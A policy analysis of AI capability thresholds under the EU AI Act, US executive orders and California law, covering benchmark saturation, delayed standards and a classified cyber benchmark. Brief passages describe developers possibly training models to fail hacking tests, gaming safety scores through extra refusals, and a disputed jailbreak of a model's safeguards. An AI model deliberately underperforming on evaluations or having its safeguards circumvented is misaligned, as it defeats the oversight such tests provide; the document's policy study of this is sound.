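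The study counts a benchmark as saturated, and so due for retirement, when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. This condition is strict enough that three models scoring 97% or 98% would keep a test in use even if the differences between them were mostly chance. Wrongly marked questions can also stop any model from reaching 99%, so the study lets the regulator lower the maximum. The rule could still retire a test late. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval had plausibly stopped separating the leading models by May 2025, but the third-best score in their table was only 94%.

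SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. OpenAI, which introduced the benchmark in 2024, said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The one-point rule would not have caught either fault. Faulty tests can even hide saturation by keeping the best models' scores below 100%. If the EU had adopted the proposed set of six benchmarks in October 2025, it would have lost one of them before the first six-monthly review.

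### Public questions and secret ones

The study's criteria make contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, hard to avoid. Providers can test their own models only if the questions are public, but public questions can end up in training data. *Bench-2-CoP* notes that OpenAI included data from MATH, one of the four benchmarks in the formula, when it trained GPT-4. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some tests hidden as a check.

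*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes a broader case for secrecy. It argues that publishing a test's questions makes the test stop being useful sooner, while publishing its procedures makes its owners more accountable. It recommends keeping current questions secret but disclosing who writes them, how the testers check for contamination and when they retire old material.

The argument rests on a simple model of a benchmark score:

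score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Validity here means how well the questions separate the leading models. If it halves, the noise doubles. A question separates these models best when it is close to the limit of what they can do, so each improvement in AI makes some questions useless. Replacements must be harder, so fewer people can write them. Private companies will also spend too little on good tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. A company whose sales or legal duties depend on a benchmark also has a reason to influence which questions go into it.

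The paper's model assumes that the cost of writing hard questions will rise faster as AI models improve, but its data support only the claim that such questions are expensive to write. The data cover pay for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The extra pay for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

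Secret questions would also create a legal problem under the AI Act. A provider could no longer run the test itself, so it might not know before release which duties applied to its model. The Commission or an independent laboratory would have to test every model that might plausibly meet the threshold. The United States had a more extreme version of this problem when it tied a rule to a classified test.

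### Whether the questions cover the risks

Even a fresh, secret benchmark can test the wrong abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A language model did the sorting, after its labels had agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The results for capabilities were:

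| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
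| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The largest figure is misleading because most of those questions only describe something visual in words. Far more questions concerned tendencies than capabilities. Over 100,000 counted as tests of "hallucination", the tendency to present false information as fact, but most were ordinary knowledge questions on which a wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

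The number of questions is a crude measure of coverage. GPQA-Diamond is useful with only 198 questions, so 31 good questions about hacking might be worth more than thousands of poor ones. The sample also excludes coding and mathematics benchmarks, as well as the confidential tests that companies commission from specialists. Of the benchmarks in the formula, only MMLU-Pro is closely related to one in the sample. Still, the sample has no questions about evading oversight, which is a gap however good the other questions are.

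The test in Article 3(64) is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, not whether it is dangerous. If dangerous abilities generally rise with general ability, scores in science and mathematics could be a reasonable way to decide which models need closer examination. They would be much weaker evidence in the examination itself, which Article 55 requires. The formula would also miss a specialised model that was mediocre at most tasks but excellent at hacking.

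### Harmful behaviour, users and generality

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, tries to close this gap by adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger. These test directly for harmful behaviour, for example by asking a model for help with something dangerous and recording whether it complies. One benchmark, AI Luminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail it more than 10% of the time.

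Safety benchmarks measure what a model tends to do, which the capability formula ignores. But a company could improve its scores on them by training the model to refuse more requests, without removing any dangerous knowledge. Vanschoren also acknowledges that the tests are immature. Tests for hacking are fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

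The proposed procedure partly defeats its own purpose. To save money, it would first give every model a cheap capability test. Weak models would generally skip the detailed safety tests unless they showed signs of manipulation or loss of control, or were intended for a sensitive field such as medicine. A model with poor general scores that was unusually helpful with biological weapons could therefore avoid the detailed tests, even though this is the kind of model that a second trigger should catch.

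Another study in the collection, the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes counting the people who use a model directly each month. The reasoning is that even a model that is not very capable can affect society through a political or gender bias if millions of people use it. Providers would report the numbers, because downloads and internet searches measure popularity rather than use, and survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model is behind it.

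Provider reports can also undercount users, because one business customer may build an app on a model and serve thousands of people. The study would therefore require large app operators to report their users too. The count would still leave out people who run a model privately on their own computers and those who only read its output. It also doesn't measure ability, so a popular homework helper would rank far above a powerful hacking model with 50 users.

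The study doesn't set a cut-off for reach, but suggests that reach might matter only when a model has millions of users. It recommends collecting reports for several months before choosing a figure. This is a sensible order. The AI Act did the reverse for capabilities, setting a threshold before there was a test for it.

The Joint Research Centre's *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* addresses the lower tier of the Act, which depends on whether a model is general-purpose at all. It rejects simple averages of benchmark scores because tests differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. Instead, a language model rates how much each question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or comprehension. A model's ability is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. The framework would then relate these levels to human performance, so that about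 one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question.

This scale has no fixed maximum because testers can add harder questions without changing what the levels mean. That makes it less prone to saturation than the four-test formula. However, the top levels are hard to calibrate, because finding one person who can answer a level 5 question might require testing about 100,000 people. The researchers propose extrapolating from easier questions. They also narrow 14 abilities to four and leave out planning, which matters for models that act on their own.

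Setting the threshold is again the hard part. The study suggests that a threshold of 4.0 would fit the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example. But in the study's table, GPT-4o's average score is 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B's is 3.73, so neither would qualify on that measure. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with only 14 billion parameters would qualify, with a score of 4.13.

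The Commission seems in no hurry to choose among these measures. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the matters to set aside.

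## The EU's high-risk rules: standards that came too late

The AI Act leaves the Commission to supply the missing measure for the most capable general-purpose models. It relies on private standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, and they missed their deadlines.

An AI system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, law enforcement and public services. Other systems are high-risk because of product-safety law. Some products, such as MRI scanners, need an independent assessment before sale under the EU laws listed in Annex I, and an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Under Article 15, their systems must also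 achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".

A high-risk system that doesn't meet the accuracy requirement cannot legally go on sale, whereas a model that reaches the threshold for high-impact capabilities takes on extra duties.

### A requirement in general words

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vague wording is deliberate. EU product-safety laws set "essential requirements", which describe the results a product must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. This has worked for lifts and machinery, and it means legislators don't have to amend the law whenever the technology changes.

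The Act uses "accuracy" more broadly than data science does, where it means the percentage of predictions that are correct. When the Commission requested the standards, it defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. Providers must list the metrics they used, justify them, and report accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. But neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes a metric for a particular use.

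Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing them.

### The choices in a melanoma detector

Their main example is software that examines pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app claimed 99.8% accuracy, but because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

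Suppose a provider tests three programs on 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. These invented results show how much depends on the metric:

| | Always "no" | Cautious program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 499 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | none | 3.5% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 74.9% |
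| F1 score | 0% | 6.7% | 50% |

Recall is the share of melanomas that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, while the F1 score combines recall and precision. Data scientists commonly use both metrics, but the cautious program scores higher on balanced accuracy and the strict one scores higher on F1. Plain accuracy does not distinguish the strict program, which misses half the cancers, from the one that misses them all.

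The provider could instead decide how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. If one missed melanoma counts as U false alarms, the cautious program's errors add up to 2U + 499 and the strict program's to 10U + 10. The cautious program is better if U is more than about 61. The provider can't work out U from statistics, and some people object on ethical grounds to weighing a patient's death against a health service's efficiency at all.

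The test data can change the result as much as the metric does. Twenty melanomas are too few for a firm estimate of recall. If a program finds 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A provider might therefore add melanomas to the test set. But if half the moles in the set were melanomas and the cautious program made errors at the same rates, its precision would rise from 3.5% to about 95%, even though the software would be no better for the public.

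The test set must also represent the patients, because melanoma can look different in different populations. Developers often sample to get the right proportions of men and women, age groups and ethnic groups, but it is harder to get every combination right. A test set could have enough women and enough Black patients but very few Black women, so developers could miss a high error rate for them.

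Finally, the provider has to choose a cut-off. Programs like these usually give each mole a score and flag those above the cut-off, so the cautious and strict programs could be the same software with different settings. The provider must then decide whether the resulting performance is good enough to sell, which could depend on whether the alternative is a dermatologist, another app or no check at all.

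CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies involved, are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities to decide what level is acceptable.

### From the request to the postponement

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. After the bodies missed it, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

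On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally decided that companies had adequate support available, and to Annex I systems twelve months after. The proposal also set final dates on which the rules would apply even without that decision.

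Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates and dropped the mechanism:

| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The Official Journal text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records Parliament's position on the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, but the Parliament's briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) confirms the June vote and mentions a letter of 13 May in which the Council undertook to accept the agreed text, so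 the political deal dates from May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. According to Recital 2, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures made compliance more burdensome than expected. Recital 40 adds that guidance was also late, as were "common specifications", the technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself as a fallback when standards are unavailable. It also states that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably and put the effective application of the rules at risk.

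### A trigger or a fixed date

Under the Commission's mechanism, the rules could have applied earlier than the dates now in force, but not later. If the Commission had decided on 1 December 2026 that support was adequate, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date.

Starting a rule when companies have the means to follow it makes sense in principle. But the proposal didn't define "adequate" support, which could include the Commission's own guidelines as well as standards. The Commission could therefore have started the rules without any harmonised standards. Companies would not have known the starting date until the Commission made its decision, and might then have had only six months to prepare.

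The mechanism would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards they help write, because finishing early would have brought their own duties forward. With a fixed date, finishing early gives them more time to prepare. This is a good reason to prefer the final version, though recital 40 gives different ones: legal certainty and avoiding further delays.

One weakness of the fixed dates is that if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless Parliament and the Council pass another postponement. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the recital includes no consequence if it fails to do so.

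### One standard by late 2026

In October 2026, CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards, on quality management systems for AI providers. The rest were still in development. The European Parliament's briefing does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, so the standard may not yet give companies a presumption of compliance.

A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and what records they keep. It could help the melanoma provider run its tests consistently, but it would not specify which metric to use or how many missed cancers are acceptable.

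The delay is partly due to the difficulty of the subject. High-risk systems range from exam marking to medical scanners, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable error rates and trade-offs across these fields. Standards bodies also tend to avoid difficult questions of value. The experts had to start work while legislators were still negotiating the requirements, which probably added to the delay.

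The amended Act adds to the standards workload. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a new paragraph in Article 40 requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply with the AI Act and the Annex I product laws together.

High-risk systems that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if they satisfy certain conditions in that law, but there is no comparable shortcut for accuracy.

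### Relief or lost protection

The case for the delay is that companies would otherwise have faced duties that nobody could verify. A provider whose system had 90% recall could not have known whether that was "appropriate", and authorities in two countries might have disagreed about the same product. Some systems also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If no such body is available, even an excellent system cannot get approval.

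This argument is strong for accuracy and independent assessments, but weaker for the other duties. Under the EU's general approach to product law, authorities should be able to judge compliance without harmonised standards. A company doesn't need an agreed accuracy metric to keep records, explain which metrics it chose or assign someone to oversee the system. The regulation still postpones all the duties together. The legislators could have kept the documentation duties on schedule and delayed only those that depended on missing standards or assessors. Authorities would then have started to see which metrics and cut-offs providers were using, which might have helped the people writing the standards.

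The case against the delay is that the public lost protection because a private process ran late. If an inaccurate system wrongly rejects someone for a job in early 2027, rules that start that December will not help them. Older laws still apply, but they cover some systems better than others. Melanoma software must comply with the EU's medical device rules, but no equivalent safety law covers a program that ranks job applicants, although data protection and discrimination law cover some of the possible harm.

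The delay will also have effects after 2027, because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Under Recital 39, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many other products, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards.

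The European Commission estimated that the whole package would save companies between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out a new impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no meaningful options to compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the scope and content of the requirements would stay the same. This reasoning overlooks the delay in applying the requirements, and the Commission did not publish a comparable estimate of the harm they might have prevented in the meantime.

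### The radio equipment precedent

The EU had recently postponed another set of product rules for the same reason. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 set cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment such as phones, smart watches and internet-connected toys. These requirements were also worded generally. A device must not harm the network, and it must have safeguards for personal data and features that protect against fraud. The requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2024.

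The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022. When it became clear that the standards would be late, the Commission postponed the starting date to 1 August 2025. It could do this with another delegated act because it had set the original date in one. The AI Act's dates are in the Act itself, so changing them required Parliament and the Council to pass a new law.

The resulting standards, a three-part series called EN 18031, came out in August 2024. The Commission cited them in the Official Journal in January 2025, about six months before the rules applied, but with restrictions. The standards let some users choose not to set a password, and the Commission refused to presume that a device allowing this complied. Other restrictions covered parental controls in toys and software updates for equipment that handles money. Manufacturers affected by a restriction could not rely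 on the standard alone and had to go to a notified body.

This precedent is fairly encouraging, because a single one-year delay was enough and the rules then took effect with usable standards. The restrictions also show that the Commission can reject parts of a standard it considers too weak, although companies may not know which parts until shortly before the deadline. But deciding how many melanomas a program may miss is much harder than checking whether a device requires a password, which an assessor can do by switching it on. The radio standards came out two years after the request, while the first AI standard took almost three and a half.

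The Commission cited EN 18031 about five months after its publication. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish the accuracy standard by about January 2027 to give companies six months with a cited standard before the Annex III rules apply.

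## The American order that left the threshold to a classified test

Two American presidents have also set capability thresholds before anyone had agreed how to measure the capabilities. Both used executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. An executive order can create new duties for companies only under a power Congress has granted, and a later president can revoke it in a day.

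### The 2023 order and its interim figures

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by their abilities. Such a model had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft and their safety test results.

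The order had no test for the dangerous abilities. It left the Commerce Department to define the "technical conditions" that would trigger reporting, without a deadline, and set three figures to apply until then:

- 10²⁶ operations of training compute for most models
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data
- 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters with fast internal networks.

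A cluster exactly at the third figure would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the first.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The draft kept the order's main interim threshold for models and added no capability test. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

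The interim figures were the only model thresholds the order ever had, and the main one, 10²⁶ FLOP, can't have covered many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted only two publicly available models above it three months after the revocation. The Commerce Department also used 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, to decide which models needed export controls. The Trump administration rescinded that framework too, but California and New York later put 10²⁶ into state law.

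### What the 2026 order asks for

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce two things. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August.

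The order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order leaves open which factors will determine the threshold and how much the public will learn about them.

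The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered, but the government has no deadline for answering. The order makes the NSA Director responsible for the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to a particular model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

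The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though many reports count from the public release. If a company planned to give partners access on 1 May and the public access on 1 June, the government's access could start on 1 April, two months before the public launch. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days.

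Unlike Biden's order, this one has no interim rule, so no model, however capable, could be a covered frontier model until the NSA Director set a threshold.

The framework is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The legal website Just Security explained that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke any. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer that disagreed with its classification would need another legal basis to challenge it.

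NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark for dangerous capabilities is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the training-compute threshold in Biden's order. That is right in principle, because training compute is only a proxy for hacking ability. However, Trump's order covers far fewer dangers than Biden's did. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful with biological weapons.

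### Restrictions before the test was due

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards because Anthropic designed it for general use.

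The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government has not published the legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as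 an export, because the model never leaves the company's servers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law might not cover it. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. He claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a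 jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models.

The classified benchmark might not have settled this dispute even if it had been ready. It is meant to measure cyber capabilities, and both sides accepted that these were strong models. They disagreed about how well Fable's safeguards worked and whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that rival models did not. Answering those questions would require testing the safeguards and comparing Fable with other models. Under the EU's guidelines, safeguards are not considered when classifying a model, but a government deciding whether to withdraw a model from the market can hardly ignore them.

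The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could hardly test its own model against that description.

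Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its leading models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. Such a system would have been useful on 12 June, because the two sides disagreed about severity.

On 26 June, before Anthropic's models were fully back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for the limited release, and the company had told it who the partners were. Officials would reportedly approve customers case by case, using unclear criteria, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

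OpenAI had its own threshold, the "critical" level for cyber risk in its internal safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the critical level, but acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. The government evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's threshold required, but it did not publish a threshold to replace it.

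On the day of the limited release, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A broad launch followed about two weeks later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light".

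The think tank argues that these events amount to licensing in practice. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its own customers. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but it is harder to tell how much of that pressure came from the order, because the Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic the same letter without it. The order might have supplied a standard for such decisions, but it had none in June.

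### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified but doesn't require secrecy for the framework, so keeping the framework secret was a separate choice.

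Some of the framework's contents leaked. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on White House meetings said that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but it reportedly does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

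If these reports are accurate, the framework has much the same gap as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. The classified benchmark may contain an exact cut-off that Axios's sources had not seen. But the reported definition doesn't specifically mention cyber capabilities, which the order makes the basis of the threshold.

The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download and run, is also new. The order's definition doesn't depend on how a company releases a model. A pre-release review suits closed models because their owners can still restrict access after release. But an open model with equal hacking ability is at least as dangerous, since nobody can recall it and users can remove its safeguards. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes experts who worry that the exemption could help Chinese developers, which make many of the best open models.

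Attempts to obtain the documents have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for them under the Freedom of Information Act, as *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published the framework.

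As a result, the public doesn't know whether the NSA Director has set a threshold or whether any model has met it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

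### Reasons to keep the test secret

A company that wants to avoid review benefits from a low score. If it knew the questions, it could train its model to fail them while leaving the model's other hacking skills intact. Secret questions make this harder, but a company could still try to make its model do badly on anything that looks like a hacking test.

Publishing a cyber test also creates a problem that publishing a science test doesn't, because good questions might draw on what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. They could show foreign governments which attacks the agency can and can't detect. Some tasks might even involve flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the test itself would then help criminals.

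These are good reasons to hide the questions, and some critics of the order accept them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that reviewing leading models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. Samuel Hammond, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, suggested that the NSA could build a private benchmark and let anyone submit a model through a portal. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian agency, to lead the work because it is more open by design.

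### What developers and the public lose

De Mooy's main objection is that developers can't predict whether the framework will cover them, which De Mooy argues they should be able to do before a training run ends. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, with a classified benchmark, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the government. Even then, the researchers who build the model might not be allowed to know why it was covered, because most of a laboratory's staff lack security clearances.

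Officials' informal explanations don't settle which models the order covers. Sacks said it was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not for routine updates, but the order doesn't contain this limit. A company whose new model was moderately better at hacking than its last one would have to guess whether the NSA shared Sacks's interpretation.

The problem matters more because, after June, few large developers are likely to feel free to ignore a threshold they don't understand. Courts sometimes require the government to give fair notice of a rule before penalising anyone for breaking it, but that principle is harder to apply to a framework that officially imposes no duties.

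De Mooy proposes borrowing from export controls, which have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. But this worked because any company could measure the length of a key. If the NSA announced a cut-off of 60% on its secret test, a developer would learn little, because it couldn't run the test.

A public threshold would therefore need a public measure. De Mooy suggests a published screen based on compute or capabilities, followed by classified tests for the models it flags. A compute screen would have the same weaknesses as the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. For a capability screen, the government could describe the abilities that concern it, for example by announcing that it will review any model that can build a complete working attack on an up-to-date browser without human help. OpenAI already tests for something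 close to this. Developers could test their own models against such a description without seeing the NSA's questions, although borderline cases would still be uncertain.

People outside the government also cannot judge whether the test is valid. If the NSA tests models with a small token budget, for example, it may miss abilities that a patient attacker could get from them. Independent researchers could spot this mistake from a description of the procedure, without seeing any questions. De Mooy reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its own assessments of models.

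The secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But in June, the government reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on other models with similar cyber capabilities, and Anthropic was already in a separate court dispute with the Pentagon. The jailbreak may have justified the difference in treatment. Without a published standard, the government can't easily show that it did, even if it acted in good faith.

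Most of these drawbacks come from keeping more than the questions secret. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the procedure, the time limits and the outcome of each review while keeping the questions classified. De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal and annual statistics. None of this would help a company train its model to fail the test, as long as the published descriptions were general enough.

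### Is there a threshold to hide?

Soon after the order came out, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested another motive for the secrecy. Ball guessed that officials were classifying the process to hide their inability to agree on a better threshold than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* recounts that Ball helped draft the US AI Action Plan before joining OpenAI. Ball therefore knows the administration well, but offered no documents or testimony to support the guess.

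Some later evidence fits it. The leaked definition is vague on the points that a working threshold would settle, and a column in Semafor similarly argued that the government didn't yet have much to hide. On the other hand, the leaked definition refers to capabilities and doesn't mention compute. The order also classified the benchmarking process before the agencies' 60 days had begun, and an intelligence agency would probably want to classify even an excellent hacking test.

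If Ball is right, the main arguments for secrecy don't apply. Publishing a compute figure wouldn't reveal test questions or which attacks the NSA can detect, and the same number was already public in Biden's 2023 order.

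## California, New York and thresholds written by the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, tells developers to write their own thresholds, whereas they can't see any threshold the NSA may have set. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

### A number for coverage, a blank for capability

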